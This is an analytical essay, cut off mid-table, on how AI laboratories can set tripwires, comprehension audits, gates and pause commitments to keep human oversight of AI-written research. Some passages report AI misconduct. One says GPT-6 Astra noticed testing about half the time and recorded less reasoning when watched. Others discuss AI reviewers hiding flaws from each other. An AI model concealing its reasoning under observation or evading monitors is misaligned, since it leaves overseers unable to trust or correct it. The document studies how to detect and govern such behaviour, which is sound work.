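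The product also makes no allowance for errors in the tests. If a company had ten tripwires and each wrongly failed 2% of safe models, the gate would block about 18% of safe models. After a few such cases, staff would probably press for exceptions. The index is zero whether one tripwire failed or six, so anyone fixing the problem needs the separate results.

Amin and colleagues developed the framework alongside a literature review and report no field test. They call for studies that compare incidents and harm to users under such gates with those under ordinary monitoring after release. Until those studies are done, the case for the gate rests on its logic, which is sound for components that are truly indispensable.

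### Comparing an index, a veto and a count

A third kind of rule counts the declining indicators and fires when there are, say, two out of four. It needs no weights or common scale, and one faulty measurement alone can't set it off.

The three rules are good at detecting different kinds of decline. The table below shows the chance that each rule fires in a given quarter, assuming that the errors in the four indicators are independent and follow a bell curve, and that the laboratory adjusts each rule to give a false alarm in 5% of quarters. In the first column, one component fails badly enough that an indicator watched alone, with the same false-alarm rate, would detect the failure 80% of the time. In the second, all four components decline by a smaller amount, which an indicator watched alone would detect 30% of the time.

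| Rule | One component fails badly | All four slip slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Index (arithmetic mean) | 34% | 72% |
| Veto on any component | 61% | 43% |
| Two of four in decline | 24% | 58% |

Averaging cancels out much of the random error, so the index is the best of the three at detecting a small decline across all four components. But it also divides a single component's failure by four, and misses it in about two quarters out of three. The veto is good at catching a single failure but weaker at detecting a small, broad decline. The count does worst when one component fails, because it triggers only if a second indicator also fires by chance.

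A veto on every component also requires strict limits. To keep false alarms at 5% overall, the laboratory must hold each of the four components to a false-alarm rate of about 1.3%. At 5% each, the four vetoes together would give a false alarm in 19% of quarters, compared with 1.4% under the two-of-four rule. This is another reason to reserve vetoes for components that nothing else can replace, and to measure those components well.

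These figures flatter all three rules, because errors in real indicators are often correlated. If every pair of indicators has the same correlation, *r*, between its errors, then averaging *n* indicators reduces random error only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of 0.5 between indicators, four are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred would be equivalent to just under two. Correlation also makes false alarms more likely under a rule that counts how many indicators fire. If the same examiner scores both comprehension and fault detection, harsh grading in one quarter can lower both scores and satisfy the two-of-four rule. In the extreme case where two of the four always fire together, the rule's false-alarm rate rises from 1.4% to about 5%.

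Correlated errors can also make all the indicators look good at once. Amin and colleagues describe this problem in AI systems that evaluate other AI systems. When the evaluator and the model share a design or training history, they tend to have the same blind spots, so people trust their agreement more than they should. A laboratory that gets its comprehension, fault-detection and monitoring scores from one AI grader has something close to a single indicator.

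But the laboratory should not discard indicators just because they move together. The OECD mentions an index of electronic business in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. The two could be duplicates or could measure different stages of adopting a technology, and nobody can tell which from the statistics alone. When two of its own indicators move together, the laboratory should ask whether one cause, such as a lenient examiner, could push both in the wrong direction.

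### Indicators that explain each other

The most useful combinations are often pairs in which one indicator helps explain the other. Chan and colleagues say their metrics of automated AI research are most useful together, because each can make up for weaknesses in the others. Their example is a rise in the use of AI for high-stakes decisions together with a rise in defects in AI-generated work.

Either change alone could be harmless. Researchers may be relying on AI more for big decisions because it has become more reliable, and defects may be increasing only in code that hardly matters. When both increase, improved reliability becomes a less plausible explanation for the greater reliance, and faulty work is more likely to be influencing important decisions. An average of the indicators could conceal this if, for instance, staff were also spending more hours on review.

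A tripwire that fires only when both indicators have risen would give few false alarms but miss more real rises. If each indicator has a 5% false-alarm rate and detects a real rise 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will fire by chance in only 0.25% of quarters, but they will both detect a real rise only 64% of the time. The tripwire also has to wait for the slower indicator, and defects can take months to surface. The laboratory could instead treat a rise in high-stakes AI use as a reason to check a sample of recent work for defects straight away.

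### How hospitals combine a total with a single warning

UK hospitals use the National Early Warning Score, now in its second version (NEWS2), which combines an index with a single-component trigger. In the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), nurses score six signs from 0 to 3: breathing rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. They add 2 points if the patient is receiving oxygen. Higher totals are worse, and the maximum is 20.

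The laboratory could imitate the way the scoring handles scaling. Each band has fixed limits, so a ward full of very sick patients doesn't change what counts as normal. Certain patients with lung disease have a lower target oxygen level, so a second oxygen scale is used for them. A blood oxygen reading of 90% scores 3 on the ordinary scale and 0 on the second.

The responses below come from the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), its *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) and its *Additional guidance*.

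| Result | Clinical risk | Minimum monitoring | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 0 | Low | Every 12 hours | Routine monitoring continues |
| Total of 1–4 | Low | Every 4–6 hours | A nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| A score of 3 on any one sign | Low to medium | Hourly | The patient's medical team reviews the case and decides whether to escalate |
| Total of 5–6 | Medium | Hourly | A clinician competent in acute illness makes an urgent assessment, within 60 minutes if the score is new |
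| Total of 7 or more | High | Continuous | A team that includes critical care skills makes an urgent or emergency assessment |

Two hypothetical patients show why the chart has both kinds of trigger. One has slightly abnormal breathing (2 points), pulse (1), temperature (1) and blood oxygen (1). None of these would cause alarm alone, but they total 5, so a clinician sees the patient within the hour. The other has a systolic blood pressure of 88, which scores 3, and is otherwise normal. She would count as low risk based on her total alone, but her medical team reviews her because a single measurement scored 3.

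*Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high...* (2015) found that the total score was more important than a high single score for telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. The study examined the original version of NEWS and compared the risk of serious outcomes within 24 hours for sets of observations totalling 3, 4 or 5, with and without a single score of 3. It also compared the workload under the full protocol with that under a rule based on the total alone.

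The Royal College of Physicians' *Outline clinical response to NEWS triggers* (2012) prescribed the same response to a score of 3 on a single measure as to a total score of 5. The 2017 version prescribes a milder response to the single 3, which seems sensible because that signal is worth checking but is less predictive than a total of 5.

This result doesn't show that a laboratory should prefer an index to a veto. An abnormal pulse is a symptom that may not matter, whereas comprehension is part of oversight. Hospitals can also compare scores with what happened to large numbers of patients within a day to learn whether a trigger is worth the work it causes. A laboratory may go years without a serious failure to compare its scores with, so it has to rely more on reasoning about which components are indispensable.

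The laboratory can still copy the structure, but it has to set the index trigger higher than the component triggers. A mean can't be below 0.5 unless at least one component is, so if the laboratory checks every component against 0.5, an index trigger at 0.5 adds nothing. An index trigger at 0.65 would fire if all four scores slipped to 0.6, which no component trigger would catch. It would not fire in the original example, where the mean is 0.70, but the comprehension score of 0.2 would set off its own trigger.

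## Turning a trend into a pass-or-fail test of human understanding

A high NEWS2 total brings a clinician to the bedside, and the clinician chooses the treatment after examining the patient. A laboratory could similarly use its reviewed share as a reason to examine some of its work closely, then decide from the findings whether anything has to stop. Managers would have less reason to argue over whether the trigger level should be 60% or 58%, because crossing it would only lead to more examinations.

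Bodkin and colleagues designed such an examination, the *comprehension audit*, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research about what they made. If they don't understand it well enough, they must stop developing it, and the laboratory must hold back every release that depends on it, until they do.

### How an audit works

The auditors are technical experts with enough access to follow the laboratory's internal code, experiments and plans. They choose a *contribution*, a meaningful unit of work for which a person or team is accountable, such as a new dataset, a change to the training recipe, or an experiment and its conclusions. One contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, no matter how much AI did.

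Auditors may pick a contribution because it is important or novel, or because a figure such as review comments per line has fallen, but they should also pick some at random. They then study the code, the experiments and the record of decisions without telling the contributors. After that, they may drop a contribution that they didn't pick at random, but they must explain why in writing. They can't fail anyone without a meeting.

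The contributors learn of the audit only when the auditors schedule that meeting, which must take place too soon for them to fill gaps in their understanding. If it doesn't happen in time, the work is on hold until it does. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to ninety minutes. Contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. They must also disclose when an answer relies on something they learned later, because the audit tests what they understood when they did the work.

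The depth of understanding they need depends on the topic:

| Topic | What contributors must show |
|---|---|
| Design, behaviour of the code, and the process they followed | Deep understanding |
| Main findings and analysis of results | Good familiarity and reasonable diligence |
| Inner workings of AI models and root causes of their behaviour | No more than the field as a whole understands |

The last row addresses the objection that nobody fully understands deep-learning models. Each important aspect needs at least one contributor who can answer questions about it, but no single person has to know everything.

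There are three grades. A *pass* may come with optional advice. A *conditional pass* covers gaps in less critical areas, or gaps left by a departing colleague, and sets a deadline for closing them. A single critical gap results in a *failure*. Contributors can appeal to a review board, which relies mainly on the record of the original meeting so that contributors don't gain extra time to study. Any restrictions stay in force during the appeal. After a failure, the pause applies to internal use of dependent systems as well as public release, and it ends when auditors verify that the contributors have closed the gap. Repeated failures bring heavier consequences for the whole unit, but managers may not punish individuals or mark them down in performance reviews.

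Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the standard with two fictional cases. In one, a five-person team has built a system that tests many versions of a model and automatically sends the best one to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code, and someone reviewed every change. The team lead explains the design well. When the auditor asks about test runs that end early, he says the system leaves them out of the ranking. In fact, the code fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody at the meeting knows whether this has ever happened, and the team fails.

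In the other case, an engineer can't explain a six-point swing in a test result and gives a flawed argument for disregarding it. The team still passes because the engineer noticed the swing, considered three possible causes and recorded the decision not to investigate further. Auditors can recommend more rigour, but they fail people only for not understanding their work.

### What seventeen audits can detect

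Suppose that a proportion *p* of the laboratory's contributions would fail an audit, and that auditors choose *n* contributions at random. Each audit ends without a failure with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them do with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Seventeen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of contributions would fail. The chance is about 83% if a tenth would fail and about 58% if one in twenty would. The auditors would need 90 audits to reach 99% in that last case.

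A single failure is strong evidence about the contribution audited, but only weak evidence about the organisation as a whole. With one failure in 17 audits, the 95% confidence interval for the overall failure rate runs from well under 1% to about 29%. Even if only 2% of contributions would fail, a laboratory that held 17 audits a quarter would have about a 75% chance of at least one failure in a year. Halting all research after the first failure would therefore be an overreaction. Several failures in the same quarter are much stronger evidence of a wider problem. The chance of three or more in 17 audits is 84% if one in four contributions would fail, but only 5% if one in twenty would.

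Nor do 17 passes prove that all is well, since a failure rate of up to 16% is still compatible with them.

The formula assumes that audits are independent, meaning that one result doesn't change the odds of the next. But contributions from the same team share people, tools and habits, so they will tend to pass or fail together. In a laboratory of 20 equally productive teams, where five understand none of their work and the other 15 understand all of theirs, a quarter of contributions would fail. If the auditors took all 17 contributions from four teams chosen at random, they would have a 72% chance of finding a failure, rather than the 99% the formula gives. If they took each from a different team, they would be certain to find one. Bodkin and colleagues therefore suggest choosing some of the audits at random or by sampling across the organisation's units.

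Auditors are more likely to find failures if they choose work that shows warning signs. If such work is three times as likely to fail as average, and the overall failure rate is 5%, then 15% of it will fail, and the chance of finding at least one failure in 17 audits rises from 58% to 94%. But auditors can't use the share of failures in these targeted audits to estimate the rate across the laboratory, so Bodkin and colleagues want separate reports on random and targeted audits.

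### Letting the reviewed share set the number of audits

The invented laboratory could tie its quarterly number of random audits to the reviewed share, as in this table.

| Reviewed share (invented) | Audits per quarter | Chance of a failure if 25% would fail | If 10% would fail | If 5% would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% or more | 9 | 92% | 61% | 37% |
| Above 60% but below 74% | 17 | 99% | 83% | 58% |
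| 60% or less | 44 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If the reviewed share falls by the usual 2 points a quarter, the number of audits rises to 17 in quarter 4 and to 44 in quarter 10. The laboratory would hold 102 audits in the six quarters between, and if each had a 5% chance of failing, the chance that all of them passed would be about 0.5%. A failed audit halts the releases that depend on the work, while a drop in the reviewed share only changes the number of audits.

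This arrangement makes false alarms less disruptive. If the share falls because agents have submitted hundreds of unreviewed spelling corrections, the laboratory holds more audits, the contributors pass, and no release is late. It also offers some protection if the share stays at 80% while reviewers understand less and less, because the laboratory always holds at least nine audits.

The extra audits take time, however. Bodkin and colleagues' estimates for a trial imply that each audit takes about 45 hours of auditors' time and 7 hours of staff time. At 44 audits a quarter, the laboratory would need about four full-time auditors and 300 hours from its own staff.

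The result is harder to interpret if the share falls to 40% and the contributors still pass. The original floor of 50% may have been too high, or the auditors may be too lenient, and more passes won't show which is true. The laboratory could check by planting bugs in the contributions that passed and asking the same people to find them. Until it has the results, it would be prudent to keep the floor as a backstop.

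### Evidence that using AI can impair understanding

Audits are worth this effort only if people lose their understanding of work that AI does for them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment with 52 developers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two short programming tasks with Trio. Half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write all the code for them. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts behind the tasks.

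The AI group's average score was 4.15 points lower out of a possible 27, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). That is about 15% of the available points, although the paper gives the difference as 17%. Anthropic, which supported the research, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group also finished about two minutes sooner, but chance could easily explain that difference.

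The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test a skill that reviewers of AI-written code particularly need. The median developer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin think resolving these errors unaided taught people to debug. They did not plan the breakdown by question type in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

How people used the assistant may matter a great deal. The four who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, and the seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. But participants chose their own approach, so the better learners may have asked better questions. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes such groups as too small to support conclusions on their own.

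Shen and Tamkin studied people who spent about an hour learning something new, whereas the laboratory's engineers work for months on code they may already know. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents need less human participation, but they did not test this.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested 35 students, academics and professional developers on code they had just produced, which is closer to what an audit measures. Each participant wrote one program by hand and another with a chatbot, and the experimenter then planted faults in both. On average, participants found 11% more faults in the code they had written by hand, and completed the task 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. The paper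 also cites two other experiments. One, with 21 people, found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. In the other, students who used a coding agent knew much less about their own code than students who used a chatbot.

These studies are all small, and they don't establish how much understanding a frontier laboratory loses. They do suggest that the loss depends on how people work, so an auditor can't infer it from how much they use AI.

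Working code doesn't prove understanding either. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) observed ten experienced developers using a coding agent on an unfamiliar codebase. One passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution, while another passed few and explained it well. The problem is older than AI assistants. *Explain Your Code* (2026) cites earlier research in which about a third of beginning students whose programs passed automated tests struggled to explain them. Failing an audit therefore doesn't show that AI caused the lack of understanding.

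*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that oversight itself can weaken people's attention and skills. Agents ask for approval so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve, and people who only approve work get less practice at doing it. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, recommends that workers regularly practise without AI, as pilots do without autopilot. It also recommends that oversight rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system, not just the presence of a reviewer.

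### Doubts about the audits

Nobody has yet piloted a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month trial in which two external auditors would hold 22 audits without the power to stop anything. They concede that finding no gaps could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the auditors couldn't detect ignorance. The organisers could reduce this ambiguity by also auditing a few volunteers who had no part in the work. Competent auditors should fail these volunteers.

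One of the trial's success criteria also looks too easy to meet. Two auditors would grade each topic separately, and the organisers would want them to agree at least 90% of the time. But if each auditor failed a random 5% of topics and passed the rest, they would still agree about 90% of the time. It would be better to measure how often they agree on which topics should fail.

Independence is harder to secure. Internal auditors may face pressure to approve a scheduled release, and external ones may depend on the laboratory for income or access. Bodkin and colleagues want the law to require external audits, stop laboratories from choosing their own auditors, and have a separate board review the auditors' work. They acknowledge that the market is small and that its firms rely mainly on laboratories volunteering to take part. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators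 access similar to an employee's, but neither promise covers testing what staff understand.

Staff might also cram for the meeting. Studying their code before an audit helps them understand it better, but it also leads auditors to overestimate how well staff understand the contributions that nobody audits. Suppose a tenth of contributions are poorly understood, and cramming lets staff pass audits on 40% of these. The failure rate falls to 6%, and the chance that 17 audits find at least one failure drops from 83% to 65%. Lenient auditors would have the same effect.

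Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice and unscripted follow-up questions to expose cramming. In their fictional case, the team's ignorance became clear only when the auditor pressed for details. They also hope the possibility of an audit will lead people to keep up their understanding. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

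The ban on AI-generated answers will need active enforcement. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the second pilot despite explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to verify compliance. An auditor can enforce the ban more easily in person, but many meetings would probably take place by video.

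Finally, grading also requires a threshold. An auditor has to decide whether a gap is "significant" and how many minor gaps add up to a serious one, and no sharp line separates adequate from inadequate understanding. Even the fictional team's pass is debatable, because the engineer admitted being unable to justify excluding the first test result, and a stricter auditor might have failed the team. Bodkin and colleagues offer written grading criteria, regular comparison of auditors' standards, and the appeal, but they describe the criteria as immature. Universities have similar trouble. *Explain Your Code* notes that human oral examinations are expensive and hard to keep consistent.

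An audit still requires judgement, but disputes about its result are easier to settle than disputes about what a 60% trigger level implies for oversight. Anyone who contests a failed audit has to argue about whether a particular team could explain a particular piece of code, and a review board can settle that from a recording. The auditors' independence matters a great deal, however, because a laboratory under deadline pressure can quietly relax that judgement.

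### Whether AI review could replace human comprehension

Some developers already rely on AI to check AI's work. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" and sees no real choice but to have one copy of GPT-6 Astra read another's output. They also mention a research agenda by Lu and co-authors to fully automate AI research without human inspection, and a startup, Recursive, that is developing self-improving AI with automated checks.

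There is a reasonable case for using AI reviewers. In the invented risk model, human reviewers miss six of the ten serious flaws each quarter when they review 50% of changes. An AI reviewer that read every change and caught 60% of flaws would miss four. If their mistakes were independent, people and AI together would miss an average of 2.4.

In mathematics, automated checking can already replace some human reading. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes a startup whose AI system produced a complete proof of a conjecture. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. People can trust such a proof without following it, as long as they understand the statement that Lean checked. Training code seldom comes with an equally precise statement of everything it should and shouldn't do, so a program has less to check it against.

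Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review as an aid to people but not a substitute for them, because nobody has shown that it is adequate. They note that Lu and co-authors and Recursive both acknowledge safety is still an open research problem. They would require human oversight of any AI that improves itself until someone makes a strong *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. They cite a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which opposed letting AI systems copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and assistance.

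This leaves room for AI review to replace much human reading if someone can show that it works. The disagreement is mainly about what laboratories may do before then and what evidence would be enough. A 60% catch rate on planted bugs would be good evidence about ordinary mistakes, but much weaker evidence about flaws that one AI system had deliberately hidden from another, or about errors that both were prone to make. Shared errors would also push the combined figure above 2.4.

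People would still need to understand that evidence well enough to judge it, even if they no longer needed to understand the code. A comprehension audit could test them on the evidence instead. The auditors would ask whoever approved the AI reviewer how they had tested it, which flaws it tends to miss and what result would make them stop using it.

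## Tying each trigger to an action, an owner and a deadline

A team may know exactly which test result should make it stop using an AI reviewer, and still carry on after seeing that result. Perhaps nobody has the authority to stop, or the person who does wants one more analysis first. Likewise, if the invented laboratory's policy is that managers "will consider appropriate measures" when the reviewed share falls below 60%, they will probably behave at 59% much as they did at 61%, because a release is due and someone can explain the latest drop.

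To turn the indicator into a tripwire, the laboratory has to settle five things while the share is still high:

- who decides,
- how long that person has,
- what happens if the time runs out without a decision,
- how someone can contest the reading, and
- what must be true before the restriction ends.

The default outcome of a missed deadline probably matters most. If work stops until somebody decides otherwise, everyone who wants it to continue has a reason to produce their evidence quickly, whereas they would benefit from delay if work continued by default.

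By August 2026 OpenAI had a default of this kind for alerts about its AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). When an alert points to a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the teams in charge have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. In September OpenAI proposed that a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. But acknowledging an alert is much easier than ruling it out, so an engineer on call could prevent the automatic pause without investigating. A quarterly figure such as the reviewed share can have a longer deadline, and two weeks should be enough to check it.

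Choosing who decides is harder. OpenAI's September proposal would have several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review each training run, and would give each of them a veto. If three reviewers each recognise an unsafe run 60% of the time, independently, then letting any one of them veto a run would stop 94% of unsafe runs, while requiring a majority would stop only 65%. Vetoes would also cause more false alarms, blocking about 14% of safe runs if each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of them. Real reviewers read the same documents and feel the same pressure, so the benefit would be smaller than these figures suggest.

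At Anthropic and OpenAI, executives who also answer for commercial results make the final decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development goes ahead. The board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees those leaders. The invented laboratory could instead give the first decision to its head of safety and let the chief executive overrule her only in writing.

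A reading may be wrong by 4 points, so managers should be able to contest it. The restriction should stay in force while they do, as Bodkin and colleagues recommend for appeals against a failed audit. The laboratory also has to limit repeat measurements. If the true share is 58%, a new sample has about a 16% chance of showing more than 60%, and four new samples would give managers a 50% chance of at least one such result. It would be better to allow one new sample, drawn by someone outside the team, and combine it with the original.

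### When to lift a restriction

Suppose a restriction begins at a reading of 60% or lower and the laboratory lifts it at 58% or higher. A reading of 59% meets both conditions, so the restriction would begin one quarter, end the next and begin again the quarter after, even if the reading stayed at 59%.

Suppose the laboratory uses 60% as the threshold for both imposing and lifting the restriction. If the true share is steady at 60%, about half the readings will fall on each side, so the restriction will start or stop every two quarters on average. If the laboratory instead requires a reading of at least 66% to lift the restriction, a true share of 60% will produce a reading that high by chance only about 0.1% of the time.

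The restriction also affects the share, so the decline can resume once the restriction is lifted. Suppose the share rises by 2 points a quarter under the restriction and falls by 2 points a quarter without it, and that both effects are immediate. If 60% is the threshold for both imposing and lifting the restriction, the laboratory imposes it at 60%, lifts it a quarter later at 62%, and imposes it again a quarter after that. If the laboratory waits until 66% to lift it, the restriction is on for three quarters and then off for three. That is less disruptive, but the cycle continues until the laboratory deals with whatever caused the decline. The condition for lifting the restriction should therefore include evidence about the cause as well as a level for the share.

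A demanding condition could keep the restriction in place indefinitely if the share recovers to 64% and settles there, even though oversight may be adequate. The laboratory can set a date, perhaps a year after the trigger fires, when managers may use planted-bug tests to argue for a lower lifting level. They shouldn't be able to make that argument in the week before a release.

### Three tiers for the reviewed share

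The invented laboratory can now attach actions to its indicators. The quarters in this table assume exact readings and a steady fall of 2 points a quarter with no effective response.

| Tier (invented) | Fires | Action | Owner | Deadline and default | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cumulative-sum alarm: quarter 6, at 68% | Investigation of the cause, and more audits | Head of engineering | Findings within six weeks, or the head of safety takes over | The head of safety accepts the explanation and the remedy |
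| 2 | Share of 60% or lower: quarter 10 | No wider permissions for AI agents, and money for more review | Head of safety | Two weeks, then the freeze starts automatically | Two readings in a row reach 66%, and the cause has gone |
| 3 | Share of 50% or lower: quarter 15 | The affected work stops | Chief executive | Two days, then the work stops automatically | Auditors confirm that staff can explain the work, and the share reaches 56% |

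Tier 1 takes little work, so the laboratory can tolerate some false alarms. The laboratory can focus the extra audits on the teams whose share has fallen most, while continuing its existing random audits.

Tier 2 is timed to allow for the three quarters a response needs to take effect. A response that begins in quarter 10, at 60%, takes effect in quarter 13, when the share is 54%. That leaves 4 points above the floor to cover measurement error. If the laboratory waited until tier 3 to begin the same response, the response would take effect in quarter 18, at 44%. Tier 3 therefore needs an action that works almost at once, such as blocking agents from making further changes.

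A deadline also lets tier 2 handle faster declines. The three-quarter response time included one quarter for managers to check the figure and agree on what to do. A two-week limit with an automatic freeze removes most of that quarter, which cuts the response time to about two quarters. The 60% level is then safe for declines of up to 3 points a quarter instead of 2.

The freeze only prevents managers from making the decline steeper, for example by letting agents merge a new class of changes without approval. Raising the reviewed share requires extra review, so the laboratory should specify how much it will pay for. Otherwise, a manager could comply by hiring one part-time contractor. At 1,000 AI-written changes a quarter, raising the share from 54% to 66% means reviewing and understanding 120 more changes each quarter.

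To act at tier 3, the laboratory must know which work is affected. An overall share of 50% may combine teams at 70% with teams at 30%. If the laboratory has 20 equally productive teams and questions reviewers about 370 changes, it examines about 18 from each team, so each team's estimate has an error of roughly 18 points either way. Some of the money released at tier 2 should pay for larger samples in the weakest teams, so that the laboratory knows which projects to stop if the overall share reaches 50%.

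Having several tiers may also encourage people to wait. At 68%, a manager can correctly say that the serious trigger is still a year away. The tier 1 deadline limits this, since someone has to explain the decline within six weeks and propose a remedy. But a laboratory that finds a cause and does nothing about it will still reach tier 2 in quarter 10.

### Tripwires and gates

A tripwire lets work continue until an alarm goes off, whereas a *gate* holds work back until someone has shown it is safe to proceed. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI proposed a gate for frontier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a practice that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli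 and Morgan, 2026) traces to safety-critical industries. A safety case applies to a given context, so an argument that a model is safe in a sealed environment doesn't cover the same model with internet access.

The two devices give different results when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the laboratory measures a reviewed share with an error of 4 points, and the floor is 50%. A tripwire that requires clear evidence of trouble fires below 46%, while a gate that requires clear evidence of safety opens above 54%. Between those levels, work continues under the tripwire but stops under the gate. With a smaller sample and an error of 9 points, that range widens to between 41% and 59%. Managers who want to proceed therefore benefit from poor measurement under a tripwire, but have a reason to pay for better measurement under a gate. The laboratory's 60% trigger level already works partly like a gate,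 because the calculation adds the measurement error to the floor.

The choice may have mattered when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, because an inconclusive safety test would not set off a tripwire but would keep a gate shut. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), Astra recognised about half the time that researchers were testing it, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. That account comes from a podcast episode that argues for slowing down, so OpenAI might well describe the decision differently.

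Gates also have a weakness, which is that someone has to judge whether the argument is good enough. Anthropic, which now also prefers arguments to fixed lists of safeguards, acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. A reviewer under deadline pressure may accept a weaker argument this year than last, and the change won't show up on any chart. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

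A laboratory can use both. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the September guidelines also include tripwires within a training run, such as thresholds that block progress if a model too often recognises that it is being tested. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use and then to public release.

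For the invented laboratory, a gate suits decisions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as starting a large training run or letting agents change the monitoring code. A gate would be impractical for each of 1,000 changes a quarter, so the tripwire is useful there.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, contained perhaps the best-known promise to stop. The company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of the policy, dated 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

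Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models on its own. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

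The policy itself puts more weight on competition. Its argument is that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. The commentator thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything.

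Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, keeps some commitments to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make such an argument, it will delay if necessary to match their safety measures. Otherwise it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. The commitments to delay therefore don't cover a close race in which one competitor is careless, when the pressure to continue is likely to be greatest.

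Anthropic has also repeatedly changed its threshold for automated research, which it added in 2024, split in two in 2025, and revised in April and July 2026. The threshold is now crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons plausibly connected with automation. The July revision clarified that progress must accelerate, so the company wouldn't count the threshold as crossed if AI only made up for a slowdown elsewhere and kept progress steady.

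The wording may soon matter. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A doubling relative to what people would have achieved without AI would not by itself meet the July definition. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and gives a reason for each revision in a public changelog, a practice the invented laboratory should copy. But a trigger doesn't firmly bind a company that can redefine it as the reading approaches it.

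The policy did work in one important case. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for relevant models, at a cost it considers reasonable, and it says it took precautions when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic kept its promise when the required action was affordable and within its power, but not when the action might have meant stopping alone. The invented laboratory therefore has a reason to prefer several limited actions, with the money set aside beforehand, to a single promise to halt everything.

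### What made OpenAI stop

OpenAI stopped some of its work in 2026. The table draws on OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, Help Net Security's account, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and thezvi's post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which quotes the Wall Street Journal.

| When | What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
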